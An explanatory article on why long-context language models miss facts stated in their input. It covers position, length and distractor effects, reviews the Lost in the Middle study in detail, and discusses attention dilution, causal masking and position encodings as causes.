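# The needle-in-a-haystack effect in long-context language models, and whether external memory reduces it

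## What does it mean for a language model to miss a fact in its input?

The needle-in-a-haystack effect is the tendency of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to overlook or misuse a fact that is plainly stated in their input. The name comes from tests in which a researcher hides one sentence (the needle) in a long text (the haystack) and asks the model a question that only that sentence answers. How often a model fails depends on the fact's position, the length of the text, and what else the text contains.

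A typical case appears in *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications. Chroma gave Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model of that year, a long chat history and asked how many days had passed between the user attending a gardening workshop and planting tomato saplings. The right answer was six, or seven counting the last day. The model replied that it could not work this out because the dates "are not provided in the chat history", although they were. Prompts in this experiment averaged about 113,000 tokens, or very roughly 85,000 words. When Chroma cut them to the 300 or so relevant tokens, every model it tested did much better.

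Models also miss clauses in contracts. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on questions about 102 real commercial contracts, such as what the renewal term is once the initial term expires. The models were given the full text and were supposed to answer "no related clause" if they found nothing relevant. When there was a relevant clause, Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave that answer about 1% of the time, GPT 4.1 about 7%, and a compressed version of the small open model Qwen3 8B about 31%. A model can keep this rate low by always quoting something, whether or not it is the right clause. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, never gave the false answer, but it scored only 0.188 on F1, a measure that rewards finding the right clauses and penalises flagging wrong ones, against 0.641 for GPT 4.1.

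A miss can be a false report that the fact is absent, or it can be a confident wrong answer. In Chroma's tests, the Claude models tended towards the first and the GPT models towards the second. In a third kind of miss, the model locates the fact but fails to use it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked a model to find x3, given that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. It answered 146. With 25,000 blank spaces inserted before the question, the model wrote that x2 equals 100, then said a few lines later that it could not find x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

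### Tokens, the context window and attention

A language model reads text as tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters or three quarters of a word per token, but notes that the count varies with the model and the language. The website AI Toolbox puts recent Claude models at about 0.555 words per token, so a million tokens would be about 555,000 words rather than 750,000.

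The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", separate from what the model learned in training, and counts the model's own response towards the limit. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. The longest contract in the ContractEval set, at about 300,000 characters, would fill roughly a tenth of either window.

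To produce its next token, a model uses a mechanism called attention, which gives every earlier token a weight and blends the information those tokens carry in proportion to the weights. The weights add up to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose some. The model repeats this process many times for each token it writes. Finding a fact depends on how much of the total weight goes to the passage that contains it. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) cites earlier work in which models answered correctly more often when that passage received more weight.

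On this description, there is little reason to expect a fact's position to matter. In the standard design, attention reaches any earlier token directly, so a date 100,000 tokens back is as reachable as one in the last line. Position doesn't change the right answer either. If a prompt contains several encyclopedia passages and asks who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, the answer is the same whether the passage about Wilhelm Röntgen comes first or second. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) turns this expectation into a standard by proposing that anyone who claims a model uses long inputs robustly should show that its accuracy barely differs between the best and worst positions of the relevant text.

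Attention makes it possible for a token to get weight, but how much it gets depends on what the model learned in training. A model can learn to assign weight better for some inputs than for others.

### Three causes that people run together

A position effect is a change in accuracy caused only by the needle's position in the input. For example, a model shows a position effect if it names the right physicist when the Röntgen passage is first among twenty passages, but the wrong one when that passage is moved to tenth and nothing else changes. Liu and colleagues measured this effect and found that their models were most accurate when the answer was near the start or end of the input and less accurate when it was in the middle, so a plot of accuracy against position is U-shaped.

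In a length effect, the needle stays the same but accuracy falls because text is added, as with the arithmetic problem and its 25,000 spaces. Du and colleagues ran several tests to isolate this effect. They padded the prompts for 1,000 multiple-choice questions to 30,000 tokens with unrelated essays, then asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to recite the material it needed for each question. It recited the material word for word in 970 cases, yet its accuracy on the questions fell by 24.2%. Because the essays might have distracted the model, they replaced them with whitespace, and accuracy still fell. They then put all the whitespace before the evidence and the evidence directly before the question, and accuracy fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, another small open model. Finally, they masked the padding so that the models could not attend to it. With 30,000 masked tokens,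 both models still lost at least 7.9 points on every task.

This is good evidence that length can hurt performance without any misleading text, though the tests don't isolate length quite as well as the paper's title implies. Putting the evidence next to the question keeps the distance between them constant, but the model can still attend to thousands of blank tokens. Masking prevents the model from attending to those tokens but leaves the evidence far from the question, so neither test removes both problems at once. The larger commercial models of the time were also much less affected by added whitespace. GPT-4o added up variables perfectly at every length and lost 7 points on school mathematics at 30,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the same mathematics.

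Distractors are the remaining cause. A distractor is a passage that resembles the needle or bears on the question but does not answer it. Ordinary filler is unrelated to both. In an example from Chroma, a model asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate returns a college professor's advice instead. Chroma found that one distractor lowered accuracy and that four lowered it further.

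Distractors reduce accuracy even when the prompt's length is constant. Gao and colleagues kept prompts at 128,000 tokens, shuffled the passages so that position would average out, and gradually replaced harmless filler with Wikipedia passages that were on the right topic but lacked the answer. Most of the harm tended to come early. For the open model Qwen2.5-7B on one question set, 58% of the total loss in accuracy came with the first tenth of the swap. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports an even steeper drop. Its experiment always included 50 wrong passages and varied only how many were easy to confuse with the right one. The model answered all 15 trials correctly with none, 10 with one, and 5 with two. Fifteen trials are too few to estimate the slope precisely, but the direction agrees with the larger study. *Lost in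 the Noise* (2026) tested models that reason in writing before they answer. Distractors more similar to the question made them reason for longer and answer less accurately, whereas longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning. This suggests that the models mistook similar passages for useful ones, rather than struggling with the amount of text.

Outside controlled experiments, the causes usually occur together, and a single score cannot separate them. The gardening question comes from *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly when it was given only the chat sessions that held the evidence, and 60.6% when it was given the whole history of about 115,000 tokens. The whole history is longer, surrounds the evidence with other sessions, and sometimes includes sessions that seem relevant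 but are not. Any of these differences could account for the 26-point drop, and probably all of them contribute. Even the design of Liu and colleagues isolates the effect of position but not of length, because they lengthened their prompts by adding documents that a search engine had ranked as relevant, so the longer prompts also contained more distractors.

The causes can also interact. *NanoKnow* (2026), which tested the small model nanochat, found that moving the answer closer to the question helped only if no distractor lay between them. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) tested a Qwen model with a million-token window, holding length and task fixed while varying distractor density and the answer's position. Accuracy fell as distractors became denser. It was also lower when the answer was in the middle of the input, though less so on easier tasks.

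### "Lost in the middle" and "needle in a haystack"

"Lost in the middle" and "needle in a haystack" have different meanings, though they are often used as synonyms. "Lost in the middle" is the finding that accuracy drops when the relevant text is in the middle of the input. "Needle in a haystack" refers to a family of tests, which may show a position effect, a length effect, trouble with distractors, or no effect at all.

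The confusion is easy to make because Liu and colleagues themselves likened their set-up to earlier "needle-in-a-haystack" experiments, which compared putting the answer at the start of the input with putting it at a random place. In November 2023, a few months after they submitted their paper, Gregory Kamradt introduced the test that most people now mean by the phrase. He hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park among essays on startups and asked models for the most fun thing to do in the city.

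Claude 2.1 did badly on Kamradt's test. According to Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, the model was reluctant to rely on a sentence that looked out of place. When Anthropic asked instead about a sentence that belonged to one of the essays, and shuffled the essays to vary its depth, the model answered correctly at every depth. Starting the model's reply with a short phrase that announced the most relevant sentence raised its score on Kamradt's test from 27% to 98%. Anthropic was explaining a failure of its own product, and it reports that the phrase also improved answers about sentences that did belong, so reluctance towards odd sentences may not be the whole explanation. Still, adding the phrase at the end of the prompt removed nearly all of the failure without moving any text in the essays. The software company Weaviate then published a note on the fix, also titled *Long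 context prompting for Claude 2.1*. In it, Hasan described the fix as a solution to the "lost in the middle" problem, although Anthropic's evidence pointed to a different problem.

The opposite pattern, a clear length effect with no visible position effect, also occurs. Chroma placed its needles at 11 depths and found that depth made no notable difference, but accuracy fell as the input grew.

### Two remedies

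One remedy is full-context reading, in which the context window is large enough for the whole document or history to fit into the prompt and the model reads all of it. Liu, Paranjape and colleagues describe its appeal in *Information overload*, a short account of the *Lost in the Middle* work written when windows were growing from about 2,000 tokens to 100,000. Nobody has to build or maintain a search system, and no search can leave out the needed fact. However, the model can still miss facts in a long prompt, as described above, and Anthropic tells developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

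The other remedy is external memory, which stores the text outside the prompt and brings back only selected parts. The simplest form is flat retrieval. A program cuts the text into pieces, searches them once for the best matches to the question, and passes those matches to the reader, the model that writes the answer from the text in its prompt. Hierarchical external memory adds levels, such as summaries above the original records. External memory leaves the reader far less text to look through, but the reader cannot use a fact that the search failed to bring back.

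*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested something close to a perfect search. It used BABILong, a test that scatters simple facts through the prose of old books, and kept every fact while shortening the prose until a quarter of the text remained. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.196 to 0.279 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.325 to 0.429, where 1 is a perfect score. Scores for the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 barely changed. When the same amount was instead cut from the middle without checking what was in it, GPT-5.5 fell from 0.921 to 0.308, because the cut usually removed the facts too. For a strong model, careless selection therefore did far more harm than the extra text, although the prompts in that test ran only to about 32,000 tokens, a small fraction of what current context windows hold.

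## What did Liu et al. (2024) test and find?

Liu and colleagues released *Lost in the Middle* as a preprint in July 2023 and published it in a journal in February 2024. In May 2023 Anthropic had expanded Claude's context window from 8,000 tokens to 100,000, and in June OpenAI had announced a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that accepted 16,000 tokens instead of 4,000. It was unclear whether models could use these longer inputs well, so the researchers gave models two tasks: answering a question from a set of Wikipedia passages, and looking up a random string in a list. In both tasks they moved the needle through the input and measured how accuracy changed.

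### The passage task

The questions came from NaturalQuestions-Open, a collection of real Google searches with answers that human annotators found in Wikipedia. The researchers used the 2,655 questions whose answer was in a paragraph rather than a list or table. They built each prompt in four steps:

1. They took a passage of about 100 words from the paragraph that the annotators had marked as containing the answer.
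2. They used a search program called Contriever to find the Wikipedia passages most relevant to the question that did not contain an accepted answer. These were the distractors, and each prompt had 9, 19 or 29 of them.
3. They listed the distractors from most to least relevant and inserted the answering passage at a chosen position. With 20 passages, for example, it went first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or twentieth.
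4. They put an instruction above the passages, telling the model to answer "using only the provided search results", and put the question below them.

Some distractors were closely related to the question. For the question about the first Nobel Prize in physics, one distractor discussed a physics prize for the discovery of a subatomic particle, and another mentioned Ramón y Cajal's 1906 Nobel Prize.

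Liu et al. marked a response as correct if it contained any of the accepted answers. They ignored everything after the first line break, so a model could not score by copying out the passages. They counted an average of about 1,500 tokens in GPT-3.5-Turbo prompts with 10 passages, 2,900 with 20 and 4,400 with 30.

Liu et al. tested six models in full. Two were open models, MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B. The other four were the ordinary and larger-context versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3.

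Two baselines help interpret the scores. In the closed-book setting, the model saw only the question and had to rely on what it had learned in training. In the oracle setting, it saw only the question and the passage containing the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly in the closed-book setting and 88.3% in the oracle setting, so the passages could add at most about 32 points.

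### Accuracy by position

The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages, for each position of the answering passage, alongside the two baselines.

| Model | Closed-book | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
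| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, falling 22 percentage points when the answering passage moved from first to tenth and recovering about 9 when it moved to the end. With that passage in tenth or fifteenth position, the model did worse than its closed-book score, measured with no passages. With 30 passages, the extended-context version's accuracy fell as low as 50.5% and was below its closed-book score at five of the seven positions tested.

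Only the two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell below their closed-book scores. The other models gained from the passages at every position, and MPT gained at least 17 points. The comparison may also make the passages look more harmful than they were. The prompts with passages included an instruction to use only the search results, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's closed-book prompts averaged 15 tokens, too few to include it. If the model missed the passage containing the answer and followed the instruction, it could not give an answer it had learned in training.

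The size and shape of the curve varied between models. With 20 passages, the gap between the best and worst positions was 22 percentage points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 for LongChat, and between 4 and 5 for MPT and Claude-1.3. LongChat's score hardly recovered when the answer was at the end, so its curve was closer to a slope than a U. With 2,655 questions, random error in any one score is about one percentage point, so the drop for GPT-3.5-Turbo is far too large to be chance, though some of the small differences between neighbouring positions could be.

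The models' ranking also depended on the position of the answering passage, so a test that always put it first would have given a misleading ranking. When the passage was first, GPT-3.5-Turbo beat Claude-1.3 by 16 points. When it was tenth, Claude-1.3 beat GPT-3.5-Turbo by 3 points. LongChat also did slightly better than GPT-3.5-Turbo in that position, although it did much worse when the models were given no passages.

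Liu et al. (2024) count a model as robust if the gap in accuracy between its best and worst positions is small, though they don't say how small. Claude-1.3 had the smallest gap of the four models in the table. A model can also have a small gap because it does equally poorly at every position, so the gap is informative only alongside accuracy. MPT's scores, for example, were nearly flat, but even its best was more than 25 points below its oracle score.

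The full set of experiments would have cost more than $6,000 with GPT-4, so the researchers tested it on a sample of 500 questions with 20 passages each. GPT-4 was more accurate than any of the other models, but its accuracy curve was still U-shaped.

### Could something other than position explain the curve?

Search engines usually put their best results first, and models might have learned to expect this. To check, the researchers shuffled the distractors and told the models that the search results were in random order. Accuracy fell slightly when the passage with the answer was first and rose slightly when it was in the middle or at the end, but the curve remained U-shaped. The expectation may explain a little of the advantage of coming first, but not most of it.

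Some questions also had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question asked which American football team Robert Griffin III played for. The annotated answer was that he was a free agent, but the Wikipedia copy used for the distractors had him at the Baltimore Ravens. A distractor could therefore contain a reasonable answer that the scoring counted as wrong. Results were similar when the researchers kept only unambiguous questions.

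Finally, they replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages. Every model became more accurate, as one would expect, since the answering passage was now often the only one that shared words with the question. But the models still had trouble using the whole input, so the position effect did not depend on having distractors that resembled the answering passage.

### Longer inputs and larger windows

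When an input fitted both versions of a model, the larger context window made almost no difference to how well the model found a passage in it. The two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo never differed by more than 0.3 points at any position, and the two versions of Claude-1.3 never by more than 0.2. Liu and colleagues concluded that extended-context models are not necessarily better at using their input. A larger window still lets a model read documents that would otherwise not fit.

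It is harder to tell from this study how much the length of the input matters. Liu and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that performance "substantially decreases as the input context grows longer", but the published abstract does not make this claim. The preprint supported it with accuracy averaged over the positions tested. Two of the three positions tested with 10 passages were at the ends of the input, where models do best, compared with two of the seven tested with 30 passages. The average would therefore have fallen even if accuracy at the start, middle and end had stayed the same.

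The extended version of GPT-3.5-Turbo shows how much this matters. Its average over all tested positions was 66.8% with 10 passages and 57.2% with 30, a fall of nearly 10 points. If one instead averages only the first, middle and last positions in each case, the fall is about 4 points. Most of that came from the middle:

| Position of the answering passage | 10 passages | 20 passages | 30 passages |
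|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76.9 | 75.7 | 73.4 |
| Middle (5th, 10th, 15th) | 61.0 | 54.1 | 50.9 |
| Last | 62.5 | 63.1 | 63.7 |

When the answering passage came last, 20 extra distractors did not lower the accuracy of this model or Claude-1.3, but the two open models lost between 3 and 6 points. The extra passages lowered the commercial models' accuracy only when the answering passage was at the start or in the middle.

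### Looking up a random string

The second task tested whether models could at least find an exact match in their input, which requires no understanding of a question or passage. The prompt contained a list of key-value pairs, in which every key and value was a random 36-character string, such as `9f4a92b9-5f69-4725-ba1e-403f08dea695`. Below the list, the prompt repeated one of the keys, and the model had to return the matching value, which an ordinary text search could find instantly.

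Liu and colleagues used lists of 75, 140 and 300 pairs (about 3,800, 7,000 and 15,000 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo), with 500 examples of each length. They varied the position of the needed pair, as they had done with the passage.

Both Claude-1.3 models were nearly perfect at every length. The others made more errors, especially with 140 or 300 pairs, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT were least accurate when the needed pair was in the middle. The lowest score, 45.6%, came from the extended version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with 300 pairs. LongChat alone tended to write code for looking up the value instead of giving it when there were 140 pairs and the needed pair was near the start.

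The results for Claude show why exact lookup should not be treated as a test of reading. The 100,000-token version could find one string among 15,000 tokens of random characters almost without error. But on 20 Wikipedia passages, which together were a fifth of that length, its best score was 16 points below its oracle score, so something other than finding an exact match was evidently limiting it.

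### Repeating the question

In both tasks, the question or key came after the data. All six models were decoder-only models, the standard design for chatbots, in which each token can attend only to the tokens before it. The question or key therefore could not affect how the models represented the data.

The researchers tried to fix the problem by putting the question both before and after the data. On the lookup task, this made every model nearly perfect at all three lengths. The extended GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had scored as low as 45.6% with 300 pairs, now scored 100% at that length.

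Repeating the query barely helped on the passage task. Accuracy rose slightly when the answering passage was first and fell slightly when it was anywhere else. One plausible reason for the difference between the tasks is that a repeated key specifies the exact characters to find, whereas a question only indicates what kind of passage would be useful. A method that completely solves an artificial lookup test may do almost nothing for questions about ordinary text.

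### Other kinds of model

Liu and colleagues tested two encoder-decoder models, Flan-UL2 and Flan-T5-XXL, on the passage task. These models first pass the input through an encoder, in which tokens can attend to later text as well as earlier text. Flan-UL2 was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. With 10 passages, which fitted within that length, its scores at the best and worst positions differed by only 1.9 points. With 20 and 30 passages, which exceeded it, its scores formed a U-shaped curve. Flan-T5-XXL showed a similar trend, with a deeper dip for longer inputs.

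Liu and colleagues suggested that an encoder might help a model judge which passage is relevant, because it reads each passage in the light of later ones. This may explain Flan-UL2's steadiness, but Flan-UL2 also differed from the other models in its training, and the contrast at this length was modest. MPT, a decoder-only model, had a gap of 4 points with 10 passages. The results show more clearly that Flan-UL2 became sensitive to position once the input exceeded the lengths it had seen in training.

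The researchers also tested whether the U-shaped curve came from instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Examples used in this training often put the instruction at the start, which might teach a model to favour the start of its input. They compared MPT-30B-Instruct with MPT-30B, the same model before instruction tuning. Both had U-shaped curves, so instruction tuning did not create the pattern. It raised accuracy throughout and reduced the gap between the best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to about 4.

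Model size affected how accuracy varied with the position of the relevant passage. Liu et al. tested Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. With 20 passages in the input, the 7-billion versions were more accurate only when the relevant passage was near the end. The two larger sizes were more accurate when it was near either the start or the end. For the 13-billion model, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 20 points before further training and 10 points after it. At 70 billion, further training made little difference to the gap.

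Earlier studies had found that language models favour recent text, but not that they also favour text at the start of the input. Liu and colleagues suggested that the models in those studies, which had fewer than a billion parameters, were too small to show this preference for the start.

The LessWrong forum post *lost in the middle replicates* describes an informal repetition that partly reproduced the finding. The author ran the published 10-passage task on a compressed version of Llama-2 7B. The model was less accurate when the answer was in the fifth passage than when it was in the first or last, though the author thought the curve looked more like a Nike swoosh than a U. That lopsided shape is consistent with a small model that mostly favours the end. The dip itself differs slightly from the original finding, perhaps because the post used 10 passages rather than 20.

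### Does retrieving more passages help?

In the experiments so far, the prompt always contained the answer. A real search system cannot guarantee this. Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the answer is among them, but it also gives the model more text to search through. To test this trade-off, Liu and colleagues used Contriever to search Wikipedia for each question and gave the model the top 5 to 50 passages, whether or not they contained the answer.

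The retriever kept finding more answers as the number of passages grew, but the reader models' accuracy leveled off much earlier. Going from 20 passages to 50 raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3. At the average passage length in the main experiment, the extra passages lengthen the input from roughly 2,900 tokens to 7,400, which increases cost and delay accordingly.

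Liu and colleagues took this as evidence that readers were not using the extra passages effectively. That is probably part of it, given how the same models behaved when the answer was certain to be present. But scores would level off somewhat even with a perfect reader. GPT-3.5-Turbo could already answer 56% of questions from memory, so finding a passage for one of those questions adds nothing to its score. Liu and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

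Liu et al. suggested moving the most relevant passages closer to the start of the prompt and retrieving fewer passages when fewer would do, but they tested neither. This retrieval experiment is the part of the study most relevant to external memory. Retrieving more text from a store outside the prompt can make the needed fact more likely to be included while barely increasing the number of correct answers.

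### The comparison with human memory

People also remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. Psychologists call this the serial-position effect, and it usually appears in tests of free recall. In these tests, participants see a list of words one at a time, then try to recall as many as they can in any order, according to *RECAPP-XPR*, a paper on a smartphone app for memory experiments. The advantage for early words is the primacy effect, and the advantage for late words is the recency effect. In a classic 1962 experiment, Murdock tested 103 psychology students on lists of 10 to 40 words, showing them one word every one or two seconds, according to Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect*.

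Liu and colleagues called the resemblance to their own curve "perhaps surprising", because attention can in principle reach any token equally well. They borrowed the terms primacy and recency for the two ends of the curve but did not claim that the causes were the same.

The U-shaped curve probably has different causes in people and language models, because people rehearse earlier items while studying later ones and models do not. In *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, Rundus and Atkinson asked people to rehearse aloud while studying a list of words. People rehearsed the early words more often than the others, and the more they rehearsed a word, the more likely they were to recall it. They were also likely to recall whatever they had been rehearsing just before the test. Together, these habits would produce a U-shaped curve.

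The tasks also differ, because a person in a free-recall test can no longer see the list, whereas the model still has the whole text available when it answers. Even in people, the curve depends on the kind of test. Poltrock and MacLeod (1977), in *Primacy and Recency in the Continuous Distractor Paradigm*, separated the words of a ten-word list with 15-second distracting tasks. When they tested people straight after a list, the primacy effect appeared if people had to recall the words, but not if they only had to recognise them.

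Later comparisons between models and people have given mixed results. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) tested models on lists of 20 facts and found U-shaped curves overall. In one version of Pythia, a family of open models, every size favoured early facts but only some favoured late ones. By contrast, the small Llama-2 models favoured late passages and showed little preference for early ones. Another version of Pythia favoured late facts more consistently, so this preference seems to depend on details of training.

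By contrast, *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) found no position effect when a model had to recognise words from 12-word lists. The model scored perfectly at every position, so the test was too easy to show a position effect even if the model has one. Position also affects people less in recognition than in recall.

### How far the results reach

The models date from 2023, and their inputs were short by current standards. The longest prompts, which contained random strings, had about 15,000 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the main passage task, which used 10 to 30 passages, prompts averaged at most about 5,000 tokens on any of the six models, so a million-token window could hold around 200 of them.

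Results on longer inputs do not always follow the U-shaped curve. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens, with the needle at six evenly spaced depths. Models generally did best with text near the end and had trouble with both the middle and the earlier parts. Some, including Llama-3, still tended to favour the beginning, but in long inputs models often did better with the needle in the middle than at the start. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* reports that the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions accurately wherever the needle was, even in inputs close to the model's limit.

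Each question also had a single needle, and the answer was usually a name or short phrase. The experiments do not test whether a model can combine facts from several places, detect that a later statement corrects an earlier one, or detect that the answer is missing. The questions came from public Google searches with answers in Wikipedia, so the models' training data probably included many of the facts. Training would help much less with questions about a private contract or a user's chat history.

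Liu et al. (2024) did not test a memory system. Their retrieval experiment used only flat retrieval, and it did not compare this with reading a whole document because the source was all of Wikipedia, which could not fit in any prompt. The study gives reasons to keep a prompt short and order its contents carefully, but it did not measure whether hierarchical external memory would find more of the facts that a model misses.

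## Why would a model use the middle of its input less well?

Liu and colleagues measured the U-shaped curve but could only suggest reasons for it. Later researchers have traced it to how models are built, how they are trained, or both. The length effect is easier to explain first, because its basic explanation is simple arithmetic that doesn't involve position.

### How a longer input dilutes attention

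A model computes attention with many small units called heads, arranged in layers. Each head scores every available token by how well it matches the head's current query. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose that the needle is a single token whose score exceeds those of n rival tokens by d, and that the rivals all have the same score. The needle's weight is then

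e^d / (e^d + n).

If the needle's lead d is 10, e^d is about 22,000, so the needle gets about 69% of the weight against 10,000 rivals but only about 2% against a million. It keeps half the weight against n rivals when e^d equals n, which means the lead must equal the natural logarithm of n.

| Rival tokens | Needle's weight with a lead of 10 | Lead needed for a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 9.2 |
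| 100,000 | 0.18 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 |

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, proved a general version of this result and tested for the effect in small Qwen3 models. They put a one-line bug into a large code repository and showed the models between 5 and 10,000 lines of the code around it. Accuracy and the share of attention on the relevant tokens both fell sharply as the surrounding code grew. The same happened with a log of bank transactions that contained one error. Longer code also contains more lines that resemble the bug, so this test does not separate the effect of length from the effect of distractors. The two are closely related in the arithmetic, since a distractor is text whose attention score is close to the needle's.

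If dilution causes errors, increasing the needle's lead should prevent some of them. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplied every score by s ln n, where n is the number of tokens and s is a constant learned in training. If the needle's lead was d before this change, its weight becomes n^(sd) / (n^(sd) + n), which approaches one as the input grows if sd is greater than one. A small model with this change, trained on 1,024 tokens at a time, found needles reasonably accurately in inputs about ten times as long, and gave them much more weight than a standard model did. However, Nakanishi changed a setting of the models' position encoding before the test without retraining them, and this hurt the standard model even on short inputs. Some of the standard model's deficit may therefore be unrelated to dilution.

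Bansal and colleagues tried a different fix. Before each model answered questions about an input, they briefly trained it on random stretches of that input, adjusting only the parameters that form the queries. On one set of questions about long dialogues, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 30.8% to 43.6%. The needle also kept more of its attention weight in long inputs, as the dilution account predicts. However, the proof that this training widens the needle's lead assumes that each step directly targets the needle, but the actual procedure doesn't use any information about where the needle is. The models may have improved partly through general practice on the text.

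The one-head picture is a large simplification. Even Nakanishi's small model had 144 heads, and one head that picks out the needle may be enough if later layers amplify its output. Most tokens in a long input also score far below the needle, so n is better read as the number of tokens with scores close to the needle's than as the length of the input. Dilution also can't explain the whole effect of length. When Du and colleagues masked the padding in their prompts, the padding could take no attention weight from the evidence, yet accuracy still fell.

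The formula contains no term for position, so a needle in the middle gets the same weight as one at either end if its lead is the same. A U-shaped curve can arise only if the needle's lead, or how later layers use the needle, depends on its position.

### The causal mask

One possible cause is the causal mask, the rule in most language models that a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. This rule gives early tokens an advantage that grows with every layer.

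If each token in a three-token input divides its attention evenly among itself and the tokens before it, the third token holds an equal mixture of all three after one layer. In the second layer, it averages the three again, but the second token is now half made up of the first, while the first still contains only itself. The first token's share of the third token's contents therefore rises from 33% to 61%. After a third layer, that share reaches 79%, and the third token's own share drops to 4%.

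Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a network made only of attention layers, the first token's share of cumulative attention approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of the text. They also trained small networks to find a matching item among eight, with the answer equally likely to be in any position. They then put the same item in two positions and varied which one had the correct label. The networks favoured the earlier position, and deeper networks favoured it more.

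This explains why the start of the input has an advantage, but not why the end does. Real models also have residual connections, so each layer adds its result to what a token already holds instead of replacing it. The last token therefore keeps a direct copy of itself through every layer. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, added these connections to the theory, using strengths measured in each model. They then predicted how much each position influences the next token and compared the predictions with measurements in 30 combinations of model and text. Turning the attention-only prediction into the measured profile would require moving the influence an average of 62% of the input's length, compared with 9% for the prediction that included residual connections. The profiles were often U-shaped.

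*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found the shape even before training, in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights. The paper also derived a formula for the mask's contribution. In a long input, a token a fraction x of the way through has an influence proportional to (ln 1/x)^(H−1) after H layers of attention alone. A token 1% of the way in therefore has 6.6 times the influence of one at the halfway point after two layers, and nearly 300 times after four. In the full network, the most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential before training, and about 1,000 times after it.

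These results concern influence, which is how much a small change to a token would alter the model's output. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to retrieval accuracy for future work, and Chowdhury does not claim that influence measures accuracy. The two can differ a great deal. In the test by Liu and colleagues, moving the answer lowered Claude-1.3's accuracy by less than 5 points, but facts in the middle would be almost unusable if a thousandfold dip in influence carried over directly to accuracy. The influence measurements also come from ordinary text, where the next word usually depends on the last few, so they do not show what happens when answering a question requires information from the middle.

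*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) seems to contradict the theory. It tracked four models layer by layer on ten-word stretches of text and found that the preference for recent words grew with depth, while a weak preference for early words faded. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the method credits information to the position that holds it at a given layer. A model's prediction comes from the last position of the final layer, so all the relevant information has to be there by then. Information from an early word that had already moved to a later position would count as recent.

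### Position encodings

Most models include a position encoding, which makes attention scores depend on the tokens' order or distance as well as their content. One kind, ALiBi, lowers each score in proportion to distance. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, a needle 1,000 tokens back would lose 10 from its score, erasing its whole lead in the earlier example. RoPE, a more common kind, takes the vectors that each head compares and rotates them by an angle that depends on position. Wu and colleagues showed that this can also weaken links between distant tokens, though much more gently than ALiBi does.

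A distance penalty favours text near the question, and the question usually comes at the end of the prompt. In the small networks of Wu and colleagues, both encodings reduced the preference for early positions, and the ALiBi-style penalty reduced it more. There is a hint of a similar effect in real models. Of the four models in the main results of Liu and colleagues, only MPT, which uses ALiBi, did clearly better when the answer came last than when it came first.

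When Wu and colleagues combined the mask with a distance penalty over several attention layers, the resulting formula had a single peak at one favoured distance from the current token. More layers moved the peak further back, and a stronger penalty moved it closer. A U-shaped curve has two favoured regions, so this result does not quite support the idea that the mask produces one arm of the U and the encoding produces the other.

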